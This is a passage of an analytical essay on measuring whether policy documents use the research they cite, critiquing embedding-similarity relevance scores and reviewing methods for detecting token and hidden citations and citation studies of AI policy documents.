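The 2,301 papers make up 4.4% of the 52,279 and are not a random sample. Each needed a DOI and a working PDF, so papers behind paywalls are probably under-represented. The study also excludes the most cited papers, which researchers and funders are most likely to present as evidence of influence. It isn't clear how many papers were excluded for this reason. Mokarrama and Alhoori put the share at under 10%, but a companion study that starts from the same 52,279 papers, *Examining the Representation of Youth in the US Policy Documents*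 (Mokarrama, Shaikh and Alhoori, 2025), puts it at under 1%.

Removing outliers is a more serious problem. An outlier here is a score far above or below the middle half of the scores. If a cited paper is irrelevant, it should get an unusually low score, so this step could remove the very papers the study was trying to find. It removed between 12% and 18% of the scored papers, and Mokarrama and Alhoori don't report how many of the removed papers had low scores.

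### How the scores work

Mokarrama and Alhoori scored the papers with twelve methods. The simplest, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. Two texts get a high score if they share distinctive words, but words with similar meanings, such as "teenagers" and "adolescents", don't count as a match.

The other eleven methods use language models to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One of the smaller models in the study, all-MiniLM-L6, produces 384 numbers. A single number usually has no obvious meaning, but texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

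The usual way to compare two embeddings is to treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For embeddings a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) explains that dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96.

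If n policy documents cite a paper p, its relevance score is the average of its cosines with those documents:

relevance(p) = [cos(p, d₁) + cos(p, d₂) + … + cos(p, dₙ)] / n

An average similarity score can hide an irrelevant citation. A paper with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to one document and 0.50 to another gets the same average as a paper that scores 0.70 on both.

Mokarrama and Alhoori compared each paper's title with the titles of the policy documents, its abstract with their full texts, and its full text with their full texts. None of these comparisons isolates the citing passage, so the scores can be misleadingly low or high. Suppose that a long report on road safety cites a study of teenagers' sleep in one paragraph about young drivers. The study is relevant to that paragraph but would probably get a low score, because most of the report is about something else. If a report on childhood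 obesity attaches an obesity study to the wrong sentence, the study would probably still get a high score.

### The results

The table shows the average scores that Mokarrama and Alhoori reported as statistically significant. A dash means they did not list the model for that comparison.

| Model | Main training text | Titles | Abstract and full text | Full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Biomedical papers, Wikipedia, books | 0.897 | 0.807 | 0.787 |
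| ClinicalBERT | Hospital records | 0.887 | 0.805 | 0.787 |
| Legal-BERT | Laws, court cases, contracts | 0.857 | 0.755 | 0.709 |
| Political-BERT | Tweets about the 2020 US election | 0.780 | – | – |
| BERT-large | Books, Wikipedia | 0.775 | – | – |
| SPECTER | Scientific papers and their citations | 0.760 | – | – |
| Sentence-T5 | Questions and answers from web forums | 0.731 | – | – |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers | 0.714 | – | – |

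TF-IDF and three models (all-distilroberta, all-mpnet and all-MiniLM) are not in the table. The three models gave the lowest scores, below even TF-IDF.

Mokarrama and Alhoori took the high scores from models trained on specialised text, especially BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, as a sign that these models suit the analysis of policy documents. They also took the scores as evidence that the cited papers are relevant. This reasoning is circular, because using the scores to support either conclusion requires already knowing that the other is true.

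They suggest that the health models scored highest because policy documents cite a lot of health research. This would not explain why Legal-BERT came third, or why a model trained on election tweets gave the titles higher scores than two models trained on scientific papers.

They also noticed that full texts scored about the same as abstracts, and suggested that people looking for evidence may rely mainly on abstracts. But the scores don't measure what officials read. An abstract summarises its paper, so the two would probably score similarly even if every official had read the whole paper.

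### What the significance test shows

Mokarrama and Alhoori used a t-test to check whether each model's average score was higher than a fixed value. They don't state this value, but we can work it out from their table. A t-score is the gap between the average and the fixed value, divided by the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average.

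SPECTER's average score is 0.760, with an interval from 0.756 to 0.764 and a t-score of 29.573. The standard error is therefore about 0.004 / 1.96 = 0.00204, and the fixed value is about 0.760 − (29.573 × 0.00204) = 0.70. Legal-BERT's full-text scores also give 0.70. The other rows give similar values, allowing for rounding, except BioBERT's abstract scores, which give about 0.77 and probably contain a misprint.

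The test shows that the average scores are above 0.70 and that sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference. It doesn't show that 0.70 separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones, and Mokarrama and Alhoori give no reason to think it does. With well over a thousand papers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For example, Legal-BERT's full-text average is only 0.709, but its p-value has fifty zeros after the decimal point.

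The table contains other errors. BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and Legal-BERT each have the same median in all three comparisons, although the averages differ by as much as 0.148. BioBERT's title scores have an average of 0.897 and a median of 0.786. The t-score implies a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation from the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The repeated medians are all within 0.001 of the full-text averages, so someone probably copied the full-text medians into the other rows. Political-BERT's confidence interval is also identical to Legal-BERT's and does not contain Political-BERT's average.

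These errors matter less than the missing baseline, but they undermine one of the paper's arguments. Mokarrama and Alhoori cite the closeness of the averages and medians as evidence that the scores are nearly normally distributed. In the table, the averages and medians are close only for the full-text scores and some of the abstract scores.

### Why unrelated texts can get high scores

Many language models give high cosines to almost any two texts, so a cosine of 0.79 may not mean that two texts are closely related, even though people tend to read it as "79% similar". In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied the embeddings of individual words in three early models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. In almost every layer, the embeddings pointed in roughly the same direction. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had an average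 cosine of almost 1.

For example, suppose that a model represents one text as (10, 1, 0) and another as (10, 0, 1). The first number is large for every text, so it carries no information about what a text means. The other numbers differ completely, but the cosine of the two texts is 100/101, or about 0.99, when it would be 0 without the first number.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measures the average cosine between random pairs of texts for nineteen models. Some models are "raw" and others are "tuned". Developers trained the tuned models further on pairs of texts so that similar texts would get similar embeddings.

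| Model | Type | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Raw | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa | Raw | 0.954 |
| ELECTRA | Raw | 0.907 |
| E5-large | Tuned | 0.696 |
| BERT-base | Raw | 0.549 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Tuned | 0.018 |
| all-mpnet | Tuned | 0.016 |

Newer raw models can have the same problem. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98 for random sentences in four Turkish models. Tuning usually lowers the average but does not always bring it close to zero, as with E5-large. Interpreting a score therefore requires measuring how the same model scores unrelated texts.

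Parupudi did not test BioBERT or ClinicalBERT, but other studies suggest that their scores need the same caution. *No means 'No'* found that BioBERT gave sentences and their negations cosines of about 0.99. In *Predicting Drug–Side Effect Relationships From Parametric Knowledge Embedded in Biomedical BERT Models*, the cosine cut-off that best separated real pairs of drugs and side effects from false ones was 0.780 for the original BioBERT and 0.289 for a tuned version, although the two models performed about equally well. These cut-offs apply to drug names, not policy documents, but a fixed threshold of 0.70 would have been too low for the original and far too high for the tuned version.

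*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It studies simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products, which give each user and each product a list of numbers and multiply the two lists to predict what the user will like. With one common way of training these models, we can triple the first number for every product and divide the first number for every user by three without changing the predictions, but the cosines between products change. For example, two products at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first number moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

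Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models trained in one particular way. With another common training method, the cosines of those models are unique. They expect similar problems in deep models such as BERT but did not show that BERT's cosines are arbitrary. Among other remedies, they suggest training a model directly on cosine similarity, which is broadly what developers do when they tune a model to compare sentences.

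### Why the lowest scores matter

The three lowest-scoring models in the youth study were all tuned on about a billion sentence pairs. Most of the high-scoring models, including BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and Legal-BERT, had no such tuning.

Mokarrama and Alhoori ran all eleven models through Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) because the framework had performed well at comparing sentences. But that performance depended on tuning, and running a raw model through the same software does not provide the same benefit. Reimers and Gurevych used different embeddings to rank pairs of sentences by similarity, then measured how well the rankings agreed with people's ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Averaging the output of raw BERT scored 0.55, below the 0.61 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed embedding. After tuning, BERT scored 0.75.

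Tests on medical text show the same weakness. *MedCPT* (2023) reports that ClinicalBERT's scores for two sets of sentence pairs had correlations of only 0.56 and 0.53 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for SPECTER. In another test, models had to rank papers by their similarity to a given paper. BioBERT scored 86.4, slightly below a standard keyword method at 87.2. Random ranking scored 77.8, so both methods beat it by less than 10 points. The youth study needed a similar comparison with random results.

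A difference in scale does not by itself make a model bad. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that six tuned models ranked sentence pairs about equally well, even though the same cosine matched very different human ratings. Pairs that one model scored near 0.8 got an average rating of 0.763 from people, on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs that another model scored near 0.8 got 0.189. Of the six models, all-mpnet had the cosines closest to people's ratings, yet it was one of the three models with the lowest similarity scores in the youth study.

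But the models in the youth study differed in more than scale, because they also ranked the papers differently. Mokarrama and Alhoori grouped models whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.70. In all three comparisons, the three tuned models with the lowest scores were in a different group from BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, and TF-IDF was in a group of its own. The choice of model therefore affects which papers look most relevant, as well as how relevant the papers look on average.

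The cited papers may still have been relevant. If all-mpnet gave them an average score of 0.40 and unrelated papers 0.02, their low score would be good evidence of relevance. The high scores from BioBERT are just as hard to interpret. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adjusts for the baseline by subtracting the average cosine of unrelated texts and dividing by one minus that average. BioBERT's full-text average was 0.787. If unrelated papers and policy documents averaged 0.50, the adjusted score would be 0.57, but if they averaged 0.78, it would be only 0.03. Mokarrama and Alhoori's results are compatible with either baseline.

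The companion study has the same problem. Mokarrama and colleagues used ClinicalBERT to compare the topics of the papers with those of the policy documents, and reported similarities of more than 70%. They did not compare the papers with policy documents on other subjects, so we can't tell whether 70% is high.

### Comparing cited papers with uncited ones

One way to give a similarity score a baseline is to score both the cited paper and a similar uncited paper against the policy document, and record which scores higher. If the cited papers are no closer to the document than the uncited ones, they should score higher about half the time.

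The table below uses invented scores for one policy document, five papers that it cites and five similar papers that it doesn't.

| Pair | Raw model: cited | Raw model: uncited | Tuned model: cited | Tuned model: uncited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
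| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the cited papers would count as relevant under the raw model but not under the tuned model. But when each cited paper is compared with an uncited one, the cited paper scores higher in three of five pairs with the raw model, which is about what chance would produce, and in four of five with the tuned model. Chance alone would produce at least four out of five about 19% of the time, so a real study would need many more pairs. If cited papers scored higher in 80 out of 100 independent comparisons, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

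This method uses only the order of a model's scores, so it doesn't matter how high they usually are. If cited papers score higher than the others only half the time, either they are no more relevant or the model's scores don't reflect relevance. Researchers can find out which by testing the model on pairs of documents whose relevance people have already judged.

The meaning of a high win rate depends on which uncited papers are used. If they are chosen at random, a high win rate would show only that officials cited papers on roughly the right subject. For a policy document about child nutrition, a study of school meals should score higher than a paper on bridge design. A harder test uses uncited papers from the same field and year, and a high win rate would then show that the cited papers were closer to the document than other papers officials could have cited. A cited paper that scores lower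 in this harder test may still be relevant, because there may be several good papers on the same question.

*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) used matched papers to study whether having an influential co-author was related to a paper's policy impact. It paired climate change papers that had no authors in common, were published no more than a year apart, and had abstracts with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A relevance study could also match on dates, but matching on text similarity would be a mistake because it would make the cited and uncited papers alike on what the study is supposed to measure, pushing the win rate towards one half.

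Reference lists can make a cited paper's similarity score too high. The full text of a policy document usually includes the titles of the papers it cites, which gives those papers an advantage even if the rest of the document is about something else. Mokarrama and Alhoori describe removing email addresses, web links and numbers from the texts, but they do not mention removing reference lists. A fair comparison would leave out the reference lists and preferably also score the citing passage alone.

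### What a sound score would still miss

A policy document can cite a relevant paper in order to reject it. For example, a government report might cite a paper that says tests for dangerous capabilities are reliable, and then argue that they are not. The two texts would share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the paper would probably get a high similarity score.

Better models have reduced this problem but not solved it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high similarity score despite their opposite meanings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple test of whether a sentence scores closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. Models with extra training on negation do better. But a document can reject a paper without using a negative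 word, for example by listing it among the studies that officials excluded from a review.

A similarity score is also a poor way to detect misreading. If an official reports that a programme reduced obesity when the study found no effect, both texts are still about obesity programmes. Mokarrama and Alhoori cite work by Dumas-Mallet and Gonon, who found that more than 10% of citations in biomedicine were plainly wrong. That figure is for scientific papers, and the rate in policy documents could be higher or lower. Most of these mistakes would probably involve a paper on the right subject, so similarity scores would not help much in finding them.

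A program would have to compare what the two texts claim to detect misreading. Reimers and Gurevych tested something close to this with arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The tuned model's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings when it had trained on all three topics, but only 0.51 when it had trained on two and was tested on the third. A model that compares arguments well in health policy might therefore do much worse in AI policy.

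Scores also can't show whether anyone read the paper. An official can copy a reference from an earlier report, or ask a colleague to find a source for a sentence already in the draft. A well-chosen paper would score high in both cases. It might even score higher than a paper the official had read carefully, because someone who searches for a source to fit a finished sentence will tend to pick one with similar wording.

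Scores can't show influence either. They depend only on the two texts, so they would be the same whether the paper changed the policy or an official added the reference afterwards.

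## How can token citations and uncredited use be detected?

A similarity score can't show whether officials drew on a paper, and researchers normally calculate it only for papers that a document cites. Comparing a document's reference list with its text can reveal more. Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (2026), in *From Evidence to Impact*, did this for clinical practice guidelines on diabetes. They used language-processing software to find token citations, which are formal references to works that the text doesn't credit, and hidden citations, which are mentions in the text that credit a work without a formal reference.

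| | Formal reference | No formal reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text credits the work | Ordinary citation | Hidden citation |
| Text doesn't credit the work | Token citation | No visible trace |

For example, a guideline contains a hidden citation if it names a well-known trial as the reason for a blood-sugar target but omits the trial from its reference list. It contains a token citation if the trial is in the reference list but the text never mentions it or its findings.

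A token citation is not necessarily symbolic, because an official may read a paper closely, write a paragraph about it, and later cut the paragraph but leave the reference. Officials can also fully credit a paper they use only symbolically, so software that finds token citations doesn't show why officials cited the papers.

### What the diabetes guidelines showed

Distel and colleagues found that both token and hidden citations were pervasive, so a count of formal citations to these guidelines would include many works that the text never credits and miss many that it does credit.

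In a comparison with scholarly citation counts and experts' ratings, hidden citations were associated with greater impact on patients and caregivers, while token citations were associated with greater scientific impact. A funder who counted only formal references could therefore reward research for being well known among scientists and overlook research that had done more for patients.

Interviews with senior guideline writers help explain why reference lists and texts differ. The writers had to balance scientific rigour against practical demands and adapt advice to local conditions. Politics within their organisations, their own preferences for certain kinds of study and their reliance on experience also affected how they used research. Any of these could make a guideline's references differ from the research behind it. For example, a national committee that adapts another country's guideline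 might keep the advice but drop some of the sources.

The link between hidden citations and impact on patients doesn't show that the research influenced the guidelines. Doctors might read a trial and change their practice years before a guideline mentions it. By then the trial may be so familiar that the guideline writers see no need to cite it, in which case the hidden citation is a result of the trial's impact.

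Researchers shouldn't treat "background" as a substitute for "token", because a background reference can have full credit in the text, for example in a sentence about how common a disease is. *Does the journal impact factor reflect the impact of German medical guideline contributions?* (2023) studied 70 guidelines and found, in a subsample, that other publications cited articles less often if the guidelines used them only for background than if they supported a specific recommendation. We would expect the opposite if background references were mostly token citations. Since they may not be, this result and the earlier finding can both be true.

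Crediting a study in the text doesn't guarantee that it's described accurately either. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2025), in *Causal language jumps in clinical practice guidelines for diabetes management*, checked 300 statements from four guidelines for causal claims stronger than those in the cited studies. A guideline that changes "patients who took the drug had fewer heart attacks" to "the drug prevents heart attacks" has used the study but may have overstated its findings.

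### How software learns which phrase stands for a paper

To find token citations, software can start from each entry in the reference list and look for it in the text. Hidden citations have no entry to start from. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, solved this problem for scientific papers by learning "catchphrases", which are phrases that reliably stand for a discovery. Their main analysis covered physics:

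1. They collected the text around citations in about 708,000 papers and paired each phrase with the paper cited there.
2. A topic model, which groups phrases and papers that tend to occur together, assigned each pair to a topic.
3. They treated a phrase as a catchphrase if more than 95% of its occurrences belonged to one topic.
4. They treated a paper as a founding paper if it accounted for more than 5% of the pairs in a topic.
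5. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's founding papers.

One of their examples is "quantum discord", a concept in quantum physics. Of the phrase's 1,919 occurrences, 1,916 (99.8%) belonged to the same topic. A 2001 paper accounted for 2,091 of the topic's 9,742 pairs (21%). An article that mentions quantum discord without citing this paper or any other founding paper of the topic therefore contains a hidden citation.

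Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, founding papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every formal one. The researchers warn, however, that dividing a topic's credit among individual papers is imprecise. A 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as formal ones. Authors were less likely to cite the founding papers of more frequently mentioned topics, and the chance of a citation fell by about 20% over 20 years.

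In most of the topics examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from authors who had cited another work, often a review or a book, that cited a founding paper. Likewise, if an official cites the International AI Safety Report instead of the experiment behind an idea, a researcher can follow the report's references back to the experiment.

To test the method, Meng and colleagues asked specialists in two fields to check ten topics each. The software found 90% of the founding papers that the specialists chose. This shows that the software usually matched phrases to the right papers, but not that every writer who used a phrase had the paper in mind. It is reasonable to assume that a physicist writing about quantum discord did, but less so for an official who may have learned a term from a newspaper or a colleague.

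### When a phrase no longer points to one paper

The method works only if a phrase and a paper are associated almost exclusively with each other. Meng and colleagues give "quantum mechanics" as an example of a phrase too general to assign to one or a few papers. As a term spreads, more people use it without a reference, but eventually it may no longer identify a particular source. The UK strategy's phrase "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" had probably stopped identifying one before officials used it.

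Searching for words from a paper's title or abstract would often miss uncredited use, because the catchphrases appeared in neither for 78.8% of the founding papers. This suggests that other people usually named the discovery later.

A phrase can also be reliable in one kind of text and misleading in another. In AI safety papers, "alignment" usually refers to the aims of AI systems, but in a government strategy it may just as easily mean agreement with EU law or with another department's plans. The word could pass the 95% test in AI papers and still produce mostly false matches in strategies. Researchers could take candidate phrases from the papers, but they would need to check how officials use them.

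### A test on court decisions

Phrase matching also fails when officials put an idea in their own words. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in French court decisions, where judges sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. The researchers wanted software to separate passages that apply an article from those that merely discuss similar facts.

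A retrieval program flagged 40,566 pairs of passages and articles as similar. OpenAI's o3 model then classified 4,206 of them as cases where the court had applied the article. Legal experts read 1,015 of these and confirmed only 450, or 44%. They also read 100 pairs that o3 had rejected and confirmed none. That is encouraging, but a sample of 100 can't rule out that up to about 3% of the rejected pairs were real cases, which would be about 1,100 of the more than 36,000 that o3 rejected.

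The experts found the task hard too. The first two gave the same answer for 66.6% of the 1,015 pairs, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A third expert settled the other 339 and decided in 92.6% of them that the court had not applied the article. The passage often described only facts or one side's claims.

Floro and colleagues measured the software with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

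F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of models tested had an F1 of 0.70, only 0.09 higher than a program that output "yes" for every pair, which would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.61. The test was deliberately hard, since it included only pairs that o3 had already accepted, rightly or wrongly. The first two experts had disagreed on two-thirds of the best system's false positives.

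The software was more useful for ranking. When it ranked pairs using several models' answers, 76% of the top 200 were real. A researcher studying AI strategies could use a similar ranking to decide which passages to read first, but not to count hidden citations.

### Can language models tell what a citation does?

Researchers have also trained and prompted language models to classify the purpose of citations in scientific papers. Two common tests are ACL-ARC, which sorts citations into background, motivation, use, extension, comparison and future work, and SciCite, which uses only background, method and result. The usual measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

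Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve models that anyone can download. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested eight such models and compared them with smaller models they had trained on labelled citations. They also report results for CiteFusion, a system that combines several trained models.

| System | Six categories | Three categories |
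|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Best prompted model, Koloveas and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Best trained model, Bezerra and Amancio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| CiteFusion | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies did not all score the same citations. None of the prompted models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But disagreements between coders would make any improvement hard to measure.

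The citing sentence mattered far more than information about the paper. When Bezerra and Amancio gave one model only the abstracts of the citing and cited papers, it scored at most 0.26 with six categories and 0.43 with three. This would be a problem for anyone using Overton's data, which often lacks the citing passage. Defining each category in the prompt raised the same model's score on the three-category test from 0.66 to 0.76.

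Average scores can hide mistakes in the categories that matter most for policy. "Extension", where a paper builds on earlier work, is one of the clearest signs of use, but the model recognised it in only 5 of 16 attempts. Those attempts covered four citations, each tested under four conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would miss extensions elsewhere.

Different models can also give different answers. *LLMs in Citation Intent Classification* (Fogelson, Thompson and Trišović, 2025) found "striking disagreement" among leading systems. Only proprietary models were accurate enough for the study, but companies can update these without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat the result.

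Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, used categories that address more directly whether a document uses the research it cites. They coded citations in papers that apply language technology to social science, and ranked the purposes by depth of engagement. Basing a method on a cited idea counted as high engagement, supporting a claim as medium, and mentioning related work as low. Only 11% of the citations showed high engagement, while 47% showed low. Similarity between the citing passage and the paper's own abstract varied little across purposes, so a similarity score would not have separated deep engagement from a passing mention.

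The annotators fully agreed on 64% of the citations. Policy documents could be harder to annotate, because officials seldom explain how they used a source, whereas scientists usually describe their methods.

There seems to be no published test of how well language models classify the purpose of citations in government policy documents. The closest work on AI policy is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies. A language model extracted the citing sentences with an F1 of 0.86. Another model searched the web to identify sources that simpler rules couldn't classify. It gave high-confidence answers for about half of them, and 620 of the 623 that the researchers checked were correct. Software can therefore find and identify many citations, but Tran and colleagues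 classified the type of source, not the purpose of the citation.

Even a correct label for a citation's purpose would not show that the source had influence. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 US federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. These citations can credit a comment fully and discuss it at length, so a search for token citations would miss them.

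### From clinical guidelines to AI strategies

Clinical guidelines are easier to study than AI strategies because their writers usually conduct an explicit evidence review, searching for studies on defined questions, and often publish a list of the studies they included. A researcher can check each listed study against the guideline's text and references. Most AI strategies have no such list, so the researcher has to decide which papers officials might have used. A researcher who checks only one institute's papers will miss papers by other groups that might explain the same passages better.

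Clinical recommendations also tend to be more specific than AI strategies. A blood-sugar target may point to a handful of trials, while a promise to "support safe and trustworthy AI" could fit thousands of papers. Such promises are common in strategies, so software that looked for papers with similar ideas would find many matches that are only weak evidence of influence.

The format of a document's references also affects what a search can find. If a strategy puts every source in a footnote, a strict search for works that appear only in the reference list will find nothing, because every source is attached to a sentence. But some footnotes may still add little to the text, such as the "See" note in the Singapore guidance. To tell whether that note is a token citation, a researcher would have to read the essay it names and compare it with the guidance. Documents that cite no research, such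 as most statutes, can't contain token citations, and any research they use is uncredited.

The link that Distel and colleagues found between hidden citations and practical impact may not hold for AI policy. They had experts' ratings of what research had done for patients and caregivers, which they could compare with citations. To test the same link for AI safety, researchers would need a similar measure of how much each paper had made AI systems safer. Without one, they couldn't tell whether a phrase was common because the research behind it was useful or just because journalists had made it popular.

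Researchers can look for uncredited use by checking for details that officials are unlikely to have come up with independently. Suppose a strategy lists five dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, and an earlier paper lists the same five in the same order, including one with an unusual name. Officials probably took the list from the paper or from another text that had copied it. If the first public draft of the strategy came out before the paper, the paper can't be the source unless officials had seen an earlier version of it. If the paper came first, researchers should also search reports and consultation responses from the months in between, because officials may have found the list there without reading the paper.

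## What have citation studies of AI policy documents found?

Several teams have used software to count links between AI policy documents and research. Their results suggest that policy documents tend to cite well-known papers and journals, and that most links are indirect, with the policy document citing another document that cites the research. None of the studies reports separate results for AI safety papers.

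### Matching policy documents to arXiv papers

*MAIR* (2021) describes an early attempt to study citations in AI policy documents, by researchers in Warsaw who were mainly interested in explainable AI. This field develops methods for showing why a model produced a particular output, and it overlaps with interpretability. In March 2021 the researchers collected 196 policy documents from databases run by the OECD and Nesta, a British innovation charity. The documents included ethical principles, reports on the state of AI, national strategies and laws.

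The researchers then searched these documents for references to 164,105 AI papers on arXiv. Their program recorded a link if it found the paper's arXiv number, or both its title and an author's name. This method doesn't require a DOI, so it can find preprints that Overton misses. It found 202 links between 37 documents and 146 papers.

The other 159 documents (81%) may still have cited research. The program couldn't find journal articles that weren't on arXiv, and it searched for references only in sections it recognised as bibliographies, so it would probably miss sources in footnotes. The researchers give no error rate for the links. They sorted the documents by function but don't report the functions of the 37 that cited papers, so we can't tell whether strategies or reports cited research more often.

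They also tested whether policy documents cite the most important papers on explainable AI. They started with 742 such papers and kept the 525 that cited, or had a citation from, another paper in the set. They then scored each paper with PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of paper p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × [PR(q₁) / L(q₁) + PR(q₂) / L(q₂) + …]

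Here N is the number of papers, q₁, q₂ and so on are the papers that cite p, and L(q) is the number of papers in the set that q cites. The constant d is usually 0.85. A paper scores highly if other high-scoring papers cite it, especially if they cite few others.

Seven policy documents cited 16 of the 525 papers, 23 times in total. Nearly half of the 16 were among the 20 papers with the highest PageRank. The cited papers' total PageRank score was much higher than the totals from 10,000 random draws of 23 papers, which used only papers from before the year of the citing policy document.

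This is reasonable evidence that the seven documents cited central papers, but the test probably exaggerates the difference. Older papers tend to have higher PageRank because they have had more time to be cited. The random draws excluded papers that were too new for the policy document to cite, but they didn't match the ages of the papers it did cite. If officials tend to cite papers that are several years old, age alone would raise the real total. Officials may also have copied references from one another's documents, so the 23 citations can't be treated as independent choices.

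The result is consistent with Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's finding that governments cite papers that are already well known, but it doesn't show whether officials used the papers.

### Famous journals and familiar authors

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study AI policy documents and the research they cite. The number of documents had grown substantially since 2018, and the United States, the EU and intergovernmental organisations produced the most. The United States was also central to producing and funding the cited research, and other rich countries and China had notable roles. The documents mostly cited journals with a high impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), notably *Nature* and *Science*.

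These journals may be prominent mainly because policy documents in general, not just those on AI, cite them often. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* examined 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations on all subjects between 2015 and 2023. These organisations had cited 6.9% of the papers in *Nature* and 4.2% of those in *Science*, compared with 0.71% of papers overall. Overton's difficulty with arXiv preprints would also make journals look more prominent.

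Papers are also more likely to be cited in policy documents if their authors have been cited there before. In the same study of intergovernmental organisations, a paper had a more than 10% chance of a policy citation if one of its authors had already written at least eight papers with policy citations. However, citations were less concentrated among a few authors in AI than in some older fields. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists with policy citations accounted for 30% of the cited papers, compared with 3.5% in data science and AI. The leading AI authors also lacked the close network of co-authors found in climate modelling.

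To test whether officials cite papers because they trust the researchers, the study paired climate papers by influential scientists with papers by others on very similar topics. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. But the study defined influential scientists by how many of their papers policy documents had cited, so some of this gap was bound to appear. A better test would identify influential scientists from earlier citations and compare only their later papers.

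### Four routes from a paper to a policy document

In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied both direct and indirect links between AI policy documents and research articles. A link is direct if the policy document cites the article, and indirect if it cites another policy document that does. They also recorded whether a document was linked to an article in more than one way, which they call reinforcement.

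The following diagram shows an example of each pathway. The arrows mean "cites".

| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct, without reinforcement | AI strategy → article |
| Direct, with reinforcement | AI strategy → article; AI strategy → second article → first article |
| Indirect, without reinforcement | AI strategy → report → article |
| Indirect, with reinforcement | AI strategy → first report → article; AI strategy → second report → article |

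Cao and colleagues collected 9,963 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links to research articles. According to their summary for the website *Information Matters*, about 6% of the links were direct (3.41% plus 2.81%) and 94% were indirect (44.95% plus 48.83%). Roughly half of each kind had reinforcement.

EU institutions and intergovernmental organisations tended to have indirect links with reinforcement, while national governments such as those of Spain and Singapore were more likely to cite articles directly. Intergovernmental organisations were also important intermediaries, so tracing a safety paper's route into a national strategy involves checking any OECD or UN reports that the strategy cites.

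The order in which organisations cite papers provides some support for this route. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* found that the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tended to cite papers before smaller, more specialised bodies did. The smaller bodies may have learned of the papers from these larger organisations. But large organisations publish more documents, so they have more chances to cite a paper first even if they don't influence what others cite.

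The pathways also differed by subject. Documents about education, business and the environment relied more on indirect links with reinforcement. Social science supported policies in many areas, while the natural sciences were becoming more important. AI policy documents therefore cite a good deal of research that isn't about AI. For example, a report on AI in schools might mostly cite studies of teaching.

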